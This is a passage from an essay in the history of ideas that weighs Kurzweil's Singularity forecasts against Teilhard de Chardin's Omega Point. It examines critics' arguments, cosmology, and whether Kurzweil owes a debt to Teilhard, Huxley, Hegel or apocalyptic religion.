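The first step is fairly well supported for life on Earth. The record of rising complexity isn't enough to establish the second. If life starts out about as simple as it can be, it has little room to vary except towards greater complexity, so some lineages would become complex even if nothing favoured complexity. Even if evolution does have a direction, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a process can move towards an endpoint without reaching it.

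Teilhard and Kurzweil both base their predictions on more than past trends. Anyone who accepts Teilhard's Omega has a reason to expect humanity to reach it. The mechanism behind Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is a reason to expect further progress, but it doesn't rule out an interruption.

Bess rejects the whole form of the argument. He groups Teilhard and Kurzweil with Hegel as thinkers who see the cosmos as an acorn growing into an oak. He says nobody could confirm such a story without standing outside history and seeing all of it, so it rests on faith and can't be proved or disproved. His objection holds for the prediction that mind will fill the universe, but it is too sweeping for Kurzweil's nearer forecasts, which have dates and can turn out wrong. Bess also says both men expect humanity to spread mind through all matter, but only Kurzweil does.

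Bess adds that real exponential processes always stop. His example is a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split two more, and the doubling continues until the fuel runs out or the explosion scatters it. He puts the number of doublings at many hundreds, but a few kilograms of uranium contain about 10²⁵ atoms, which just over 80 doublings would use up.

Kurzweil can accept the principle. He says that any one technology slows down, and he relies on a new one to take over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. His figures also imply that growth stops, since there is room for about 246 doublings between the 10¹⁶ calculations per second he assigns to a human brain and the 10⁹⁰ he allows the universe. So he and Bess disagree about when growth ends, and the chain reaction can't settle that, because it stops only after the explosion.

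Not all transhumanists believe in a final state. According to Villegas, the philosopher Max More's "extropian" transhumanism promises perpetual progress and repudiates the Omega Point. More still has to show that progress will continue, but not that it leads to a particular end. Villegas himself thinks transhumanists do have an endpoint, which is digital immortality.

### The Final Anthropic Principle

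Steinhart defends Teilhard but accepts much of this criticism. He explains the criticism using three principles that the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler distinguished in 1986. The Weak Anthropic Principle, which hardly anyone disputes, requires any theory of the universe to be consistent with the existence of the beings who state it. The Strong Anthropic Principle holds that the universe must have properties that allow life to develop at some stage. The Final Anthropic Principle holds that intelligent information-processing must come into existence, and that once it exists "it will never die out".

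Steinhart thinks Teilhard clearly held the final principle, in a version that also promises the perfection of humanity. He concedes that any version of the principle is hard to defend, and therefore so is every theory of an Omega Point. Tipler had argued that the principle is beautiful and that beautiful postulates are more likely to be true. Steinhart calls this argument very weak, and says that for Teilhard the principle was a matter of religious faith.

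Barrow and Tipler expected the universe to collapse in a Big Crunch, which would supply unlimited energy for computing. Astronomers have since found that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and Steinhart accepts that this appears to refute their theory.

His fallback is that some civilisation may reach the last epochs even if humanity does not. If *N* civilisations each have an independent chance *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. For a thousand civilisations, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, this is about 63%. But nobody knows *N* or *p*, and if some obstacle stops every civilisation, the number of attempts would not matter.

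### Fifteen lists of milestones

Kurzweil's evidence for the trend includes a chart of major events in the history of life and technology. Critics could say he chose events to suit his theory, so in *The Singularity Is Near* he used fifteen lists from other sources, including the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar". He plotted how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, with both scales logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line.

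On a line at 45 degrees, the gap between an event *T* years ago and the next event is always a fixed fraction *c* of *T*. The next event then happened (1 − *c*)*T* years ago, the one after it (1 − *c*)²*T* years ago, and so on. With *c* = 0.9, an event a million years ago is followed by events 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years ago. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* converts the gaps in such series into a number of events per year. On the idealised line that number is 1/(*cT*), which becomes infinite when *T* reaches zero, the date on which somebody drew up the list.

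In a 2005 reply on the Washington Monthly's website, Kurzweil wrote that it is "not valid to extend the line", and that the chart shows only that change has accelerated in the past. Its logarithmic scale of years before the present cannot show future dates. For the forward trend he pointed to another chart, of how quickly people adopted the telephone, television and mobile phones. He therefore partly agrees with the objection that a past trend doesn't guarantee a future one. Without the first chart, his forecast depends on his proposed mechanism and on much shorter runs of data.

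Even the past acceleration may be partly an illusion. According to *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blog post, the pattern arises because people who make lists of events tie their timelines to the present day. Someone who picks one event for each power of ten in years before the present will get a straight line, whatever happened in between. A chronicler with the same habit in 1700 would have found history accelerating towards 1700. Kurzweil's use of fifteen lists shows that he didn't invent the pattern, but it can't correct for a habit that all the list makers share.

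An earlier post on the same blog offers a second explanation, which covers only the last two thousand years. If people make two breakthroughs per century for every billion people alive, breakthroughs will come faster as the population grows, even if no breakthrough makes the next one easier. The acceleration would then end when the population levels off, unless machines begin inventing, as Kurzweil expects.

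*Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* raises a plainer objection to his charts of individual technologies. It suggests that he cherry-picked them, since he doesn't mention the many technologies that have broken his law. Airliners, for instance, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. This objection does little to weaken his forecasts about computing, where he has decades of measurements, but it considerably weakens a law meant to cover evolution in general.

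### Room for catastrophe

Bess complains that Kurzweil has no sense of the tragic. Bess thinks it silly to talk of humanity's inevitable advance after Auschwitz, Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which came close to nuclear war. He argues that people might fill the universe with intelligence or their own neighbourhood with radioactive waste, and concludes that they probably have no fixed destiny.

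The charge fits Teilhard better. In *The Phenomenon of Man* he lists ways the world might end early, including a cosmic collision, microbes, sterility and war. He grants that they are possible in theory but says he is sure "that they will not happen". This doesn't quite contradict the doubts in his postscript, because he rules out only a premature accident and still allows that part of humanity may refuse Omega at the end. But it is hard to reconcile with Delio's picture of him as a realist who knew that evolution "could wither as easily as it could flourish".

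Teilhard bases his confidence on "all we learn from past evolution", but the Weak Anthropic Principle shows why that is poor evidence. Observers can look back over life's history only where life has survived, so they would see an unbroken past whether the odds of survival had been good or terrible.

Kurzweil accepts that disaster is possible. He devotes a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* to the dangers of the technologies he welcomes, including engineered viruses, nanobots that copy themselves without limit and hostile artificial intelligence, and he discusses defences against them. Bess is therefore wrong if he means that Kurzweil ignores these dangers, but he is right that they have little effect on Kurzweil's conclusion. Kurzweil still treats it as certain that our civilisation will fill the universe, which it can't be if we might destroy ourselves this century.

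## Whether Kurzweil and other singularity writers knew they were following Teilhard

Kurzweil could have arrived at ideas like Teilhard's in several ways. He could have read Teilhard, or read about him, and knowingly adopted his ideas, or he could have picked them up from other writers without learning where they came from. Both men could also have drawn on much older religious beliefs about the end of the world. These explanations can overlap, since Teilhard had inherited those older beliefs. The argument that Kurzweil knowingly adopted Teilhard's ideas rests mainly on his failure to mention Teilhard.

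### The argument from silence

Wiley argues that Kurzweil must have known about Teilhard. Interest in Teilhard had faded after a brief period of popularity, but it revived in the 1990s, when the early internet made his idea of the noosphere look prophetic. His name began to appear in *Wired*, the leading technology magazine of the decade, and in two 1998 books, Jennifer Cobb's *Cybergrace* and Erik Davis's *TechGnosis*. Wiley thinks it "nearly impossible" that Kurzweil missed this. Yet by Wiley's account, the six hundred pages of *The Singularity Is Near* never mention Teilhard. Wiley finds the omission telling and concludes that Kurzweil took his vision from theology rather than from working out what is most likely to happen.

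Kurzweil knew people who could have introduced him to Teilhard's ideas, but that doesn't show that he had read Teilhard or noticed the likeness. He told Hamilton (2005), in *Chasing Immortality*, that he gave the computer scientist Bill Joy a copy of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in September 1998, which led Joy to write a *Wired* cover story on the dangers of new technology. In his 2005 book, which has more than a hundred pages of notes, Kurzweil thanks a research team of sixteen people, some of whom had probably heard of Teilhard.

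Silence is also poor evidence of borrowing, because a writer who had never come across Teilhard would not mention him either. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Kurzweil borrowed from Teilhard, that otherwise he had never heard of him, and that a borrower would hide the influence 60% of the time. In 100 such cases, 30 of the 50 borrowers would say nothing, and so would all 50 of the others. Given Kurzweil's silence, the chance that he was a borrower would then fall from 50% to 37.5%, because only 30 of the 80 silent writers borrowed. A different figure for how often borrowers hide the influence would change the size of the drop, but silence could never raise the chance above 50%.

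Wiley avoids this result only by ruling out the possibility that Kurzweil didn't know Teilhard's theory. If Kurzweil did know it, his silence is more surprising, but he was not necessarily hiding anything. He may have thought a priest's argument from faith was irrelevant to a forecast about computers, or he may have known little more than Teilhard's name.

Wiley suggests that Kurzweil's motive was to have people take his theories as science and not as articles of faith. But Kurzweil was fairly open about the religious side of his forecasts. In Religion & Ethics NewsWeekly's *Ray Kurzweil Extended Interview*, he calls evolution "a spiritual process" that makes entities "more godlike". Geraci (2010) points out in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that Kurzweil has described the work as a "spiritual quest" and written of the need for a new religion. Geraci thinks commentators overlook how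 honestly Kurzweil and similar writers make their spiritual claims. Someone who talks like this in public has little reason to hide a debt to a religious thinker, although Kurzweil might have found it more awkward to credit a Catholic priest than to talk about God in general terms.

Wiley weakens his own case at the end of his essay. He writes that the belief that humanity would eventually become divine through knowledge lay hidden beneath Enlightenment thought and produced Goethe's *Faust*. If the belief is that old and widespread, Kurzweil could have found it in many places besides Teilhard.

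### The sources Kurzweil names

Kurzweil gives his own history of the idea in the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. He begins with the mathematician John von Neumann, who said in the 1950s that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. He then turns to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote about a "technological singularity" in a magazine article in 1983, a novel in 1986 and a paper for a NASA symposium in 1993.

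Kurzweil also lists the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose *Mind Children* (1988) predicted machines more intelligent than humans, and the Australian writer Damien Broderick, who called the coming acceleration "the Spike". The most recent writer he lists is John Smart, who sees the Singularity as the result of technology using matter, energy, space and time more and more efficiently.

The early part of this history shows no obvious influence from Teilhard. Von Neumann died in February 1957, little more than a year after *The Phenomenon of Man* appeared in French and two years before the English translation. Good's argument is about machine design and doesn't depend on any view of cosmic evolution. Kurzweil could have taken nearly everything in his account of the Singularity itself from these writers.

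The influence of von Neumann and Good explains Kurzweil's sixth epoch less well, since neither mentions a universe that wakes up, at least in the passages he quotes. Kurzweil writes that he began to reflect on civilisation's place in the universe after publishing *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. But in a passage from that book that Steinhart quotes, he already calls the fate of the universe "a decision yet to be made" by intelligent beings. He wrote the book in 1998, so the timing allows some influence from the Teilhard revival, but equally from Moravec, who had been writing about such things for a decade.

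Kurzweil could also easily have heard of Teilhard while growing up, though he doesn't say that he did. The children at his Unitarian church spent six months on each religion, attending its services, reading its books and talking with its leaders. Kurzweil says this taught him that there are "many paths to the truth". He was about eleven when Teilhard's book came out in English, and he recalls being as absorbed as his peers in the cultural movements of the 1960s. He isn't sure when he first became aware of the Singularity, and describes "a progressive awakening", so he might well have forgotten where part of the idea came from.

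Teilhard doesn't come up in Kurzweil's interviews with *What Is Enlightenment?*, a magazine about spiritual evolution whose readers might have expected it. In the 2003 excerpts, the interviewer raised the theory that the universe is already intelligent, without naming anyone who held it. The 2005 interview is less informative about influence, because the interviewer, Hamilton, asked mainly about living longer. Kurzweil told him that religion has only "a mystical answer" to how people transcend death, whereas technology achieves transcendence in the physical world. Teilhard would have been an obvious person to mention, since he refused to separate the two kinds of transcendence.

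In the 2003 excerpts, Kurzweil complained that cosmologists never give intelligence any role in the destiny of the universe. John Barrow and Frank Tipler had given it one in 1986, in a long book on cosmology from Oxford University Press. Kurzweil had not read them, had forgotten them, or was exaggerating. Since he left out predecessors in physics too, his silence about Teilhard need not have anything to do with religion.

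Kurzweil's views on consciousness are close to Teilhard's. In *Ray Kurzweil* (2009), an interview with the transhumanist magazine *h+*, he said his favorite theory was that anything becomes conscious once it reaches a certain level of "purposeful complexity". Random data don't have this kind of complexity, and a telephone directory has little of it because it is mostly an arbitrary list. On this theory, humans are more conscious than cats, and cats more than worms. He added that the sun is conscious too, though probably less so than a cat.

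This is very nearly Teilhard's law of complexity-consciousness, including the trace of mind in inanimate matter. Kurzweil told h+ that he had been thinking about consciousness for fifty years, since junior high school. He discussed the physicist Roger Penrose, the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff and the information theorist Claude Shannon, but not Teilhard. Kurzweil could still have found the idea elsewhere, since, as Steinhart notes, many thinkers of Teilhard's time believed that all material things have some degree of mind.

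### From the Omega Point to *Mind Children*

Steinhart proposes a line of influence in which Barrow and Tipler developed Teilhard's theory, Moravec and other transhumanists took up their version, and Kurzweil arrived at a weaker one. He concludes that many transhumanists work within Teilhard's framework without knowing it is his.

The first step, from Teilhard to Barrow and Tipler, is well established, because they openly used the name Omega Point and reinterpreted Teilhard in terms of computing. They treat the soul as a program that happens to run on a human body, so they take Teilhard's claim that souls meet at the Omega Point to mean that a single computer runs all those programs.

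They also gave Teilhard's convergence a physical form, the collapse of the universe in a Big Crunch. Life spreads from the Earth and occupies half the universe by about the time the collapse begins. It then uses the energy of the collapse more and more efficiently, so computing power grows without limit. Time ends after a finite period, but by then the universe has become an infinitely powerful computer.

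The theory fails if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, as astronomers have observed since 1998. Matter would thin out and cool, and distant galaxies would move apart until no signal could pass between them, so life could not draw on the energy of a collapse or gather everything into one computer. Steinhart observes that Kurzweil's version doesn't depend on a collapse, but acceleration is a problem for it too, because many galaxies are already receding too fast for anything travelling at the speed of light to reach them. Intelligence could not fill the whole universe unless it found a way round that limit or changed the expansion itself.

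Barrow and Tipler's influence on Moravec is harder to establish. In *Mind Children*, which came out two years after their book, Moravec wrote that future minds could bring back the dead by simulating them. That sounds like Tipler, but Tipler published an article on the Omega Point in the same year as *Mind Children*, so on the dates alone either man could have influenced the other. The idea of copying a mind into a machine can't have come from Barrow and Tipler's book, because Geraci traces it in Moravec's work to a 1978 article in *Analog*, a science fiction magazine.

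Kurzweil cites both of Moravec's books and thanks him for reviewing the material on artificial intelligence and robotics before publication. In *Robot* (1999), Moravec described machines moving out across the universe and leaving behind a world with "less action and even more thought". Kurzweil's sixth epoch is much the same. Max More, whose extropian philosophy explicitly rejected the Omega Point, was another of Kurzweil's expert readers. At least one person who read the manuscript therefore knew the term, though perhaps in Tipler's sense.

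If the idea did reach Kurzweil by this route, it had lost most of what was distinctive about Teilhard and amounted to little more than a belief that evolution is producing a godlike mind. Barrow and Tipler replaced an Omega that already exists with a computer that forms at the end of time. Moravec and Kurzweil predicted that intelligence would spread into space, which Teilhard considered a dead end. None of them made love the force that unites minds.

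Steinhart's claim about unconscious inheritance is difficult to test. He defines an Omega Point theory as any theory on which the universe is evolving towards a godlike final state, and a writer could hold such a theory without owing anything to Teilhard. As evidence that transhumanists have forgotten their debt, he points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's detailed history of their movement mentions Teilhard only once, in passing. Bostrom could equally have said so little because Teilhard had little influence on the movement. Steinhart is probably right about the writers who learned of the Omega Point from Tipler, but he has much less evidence in Kurzweil's case.

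### Julian Huxley

Teilhard may also have influenced singularity writers through Julian Huxley, his friend and one of his closest allies in science, who wrote the introduction to *The Phenomenon of Man*. In 1957 Huxley published an essay called "Transhumanism", a word he used for the belief that humanity can go beyond itself while remaining human. Later transhumanists use the same name for their movement.

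*The Omega Network* (Techgnosis, 2008), which Erik Davis adapted from his book *TechGnosis*, presents Teilhard as echoing Huxley. It quotes Huxley's view that evolution now works mainly at "the social and conscious level", because people pass on experience much faster than heredity can change them. Kurzweil makes a similar point when he treats technology as the continuation of biological evolution. He could have got this idea from Huxley, directly or indirectly, rather than from Teilhard, and Huxley's transhumanism did not include an Omega Point.

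Davis is also cautious. He writes that the Omega Point "clearly foreshadows" the Singularity, which claims a resemblance but leaves open whether anyone passed the idea on. In the same passage, he says the Singularity resembles older religious accounts of the end of history.

### Older beliefs about becoming godlike

In *The Singularity: A Crucial Phase in Divine Self-Actualization?*, the philosopher Zimmerman (2008) traces Kurzweil's ideas to theosis, the Christian doctrine that God became human so that humans could become like God. He thinks writers who expect technology to produce beings greater than humans draw on this doctrine "whether wittingly or unwittingly".

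Zimmerman finds the doctrine in St Paul, who hoped for glorified human bodies in a creation set free from decay. Luther repeated it in 1515, when he wrote that God becomes man "in order that man should become God". He thought this depended on God's grace and couldn't be achieved by human effort. The German philosopher Hegel, a Lutheran who had studied theology at Tübingen, made this transformation part of history. He held that God, or Spirit, becomes fully actual only as human beings come to understand the world and themselves. He repeated a description of nature as "petrified intelligence", which Spirit gradually recognises as its own.

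Kurzweil differs most from Teilhard on whether God already exists, and here he resembles Hegel. Teilhard insisted that Omega exists already, while Kurzweil says God doesn't exist yet but will, and for Hegel God is complete only at the end of the process. Kurzweil also expects intelligence to awaken "dumb" matter, much as Hegel's Spirit finds itself in petrified nature. Zimmerman acknowledges that Hegel differs from Kurzweil in an important way, since he gave technology a much smaller role and didn't expect other beings to surpass humanity.

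None of this shows that Kurzweil had read Hegel. Zimmerman mentions the American essayist Ralph Waldo Emerson as a possible intermediary. Emerson wrote in 1836 that man "has access to the entire mind of the Creator". He had once been a Unitarian minister, so the Unitarian church in which Kurzweil grew up had some connection with this way of thinking. But Emerson's role as intermediary is a guess, no better documented than the guess that Kurzweil read about Teilhard in *Wired*.

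Geraci looks further back, to Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writings such as 1 Enoch, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation. Their writers expected God to defeat evil soon and set up a perfect kingdom, where the faithful would live forever in glorified bodies. According to Geraci, Moravec and Kurzweil tell the same story with evolution in place of God. The body's limitations take the place of evil, and people escape them by copying their minds into machines and living in virtual worlds, where even the dead can return. He calls this belief Apocalyptic AI.

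This ancestry explains some things that Teilhard's influence would not. Kurzweil, like the early Christians, expects the great change within decades, whereas Teilhard thought an immense period remained before the end. Kurzweil also hopes to use computers to bring back the dead, which Teilhard did not plan.

Geraci supports his argument by comparing the West with Japan. In Shinto, natural and manufactured objects can both have spiritual power, and in the early days of industrial robots some factories had Shinto priests perform rituals when the machines arrived. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood. Geraci thinks these traditions helped the Japanese welcome robots into ordinary life, without the hope of escaping the body that he finds in Moravec and Kurzweil. The comparison makes it plausible that religion affects what people expect of machines. But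 Japan and the West differ in many other ways, and two cases can't show that religion caused this difference.

Singularity writers may also have drawn on sources other than religion. DeLashmutt (2006), in *A Better Life Through Information Technology*, groups Kurzweil with Moravec and Tipler because all three look to computers to save the individual and the cosmos. He connects their outlook with research on artificial intelligence since the 1960s, which encouraged people to apply computing to everything from thought to the destiny of the universe. The idea that history accelerates is also older than Teilhard's book. The American historian Henry Adams proposed a "law of acceleration" in 1904, and in 1909 he described history as passing ever faster through mechanical, electrical and "ethereal" phases.

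Critics call the Singularity the "Rapture of the Nerds", after the belief that Christ will lift the faithful into the sky before the end of the world. When h+ magazine asked Kurzweil about the phrase, he replied that advanced technology always seems magical to those who don't have it, and that his future isn't a utopia because it brings new dangers. He defended his forecast but didn't explain why it looks so much like the religious belief.

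Kurzweil's forecast resembles popular Christian prophecy in several ways. *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), a best-selling book about biblical prophecy by the American evangelist Hal Lindsey and Carole Carlson, described stages leading from current events to a new heaven and earth. It suggested that the final events might begin within about forty years of the founding of Israel in 1948. Kurzweil also expects a transformation within a generation or so, through stages that people can know in advance, ending in a changed universe. He discusses John Smart's suggestion that advanced civilisations might fill their region of space with intelligence, create a new universe and leave for it. This is a little like both the Rapture and Teilhard's idea of humanity leaving the Earth for Omega, although Smart's civilisations would have to create the place they go to.
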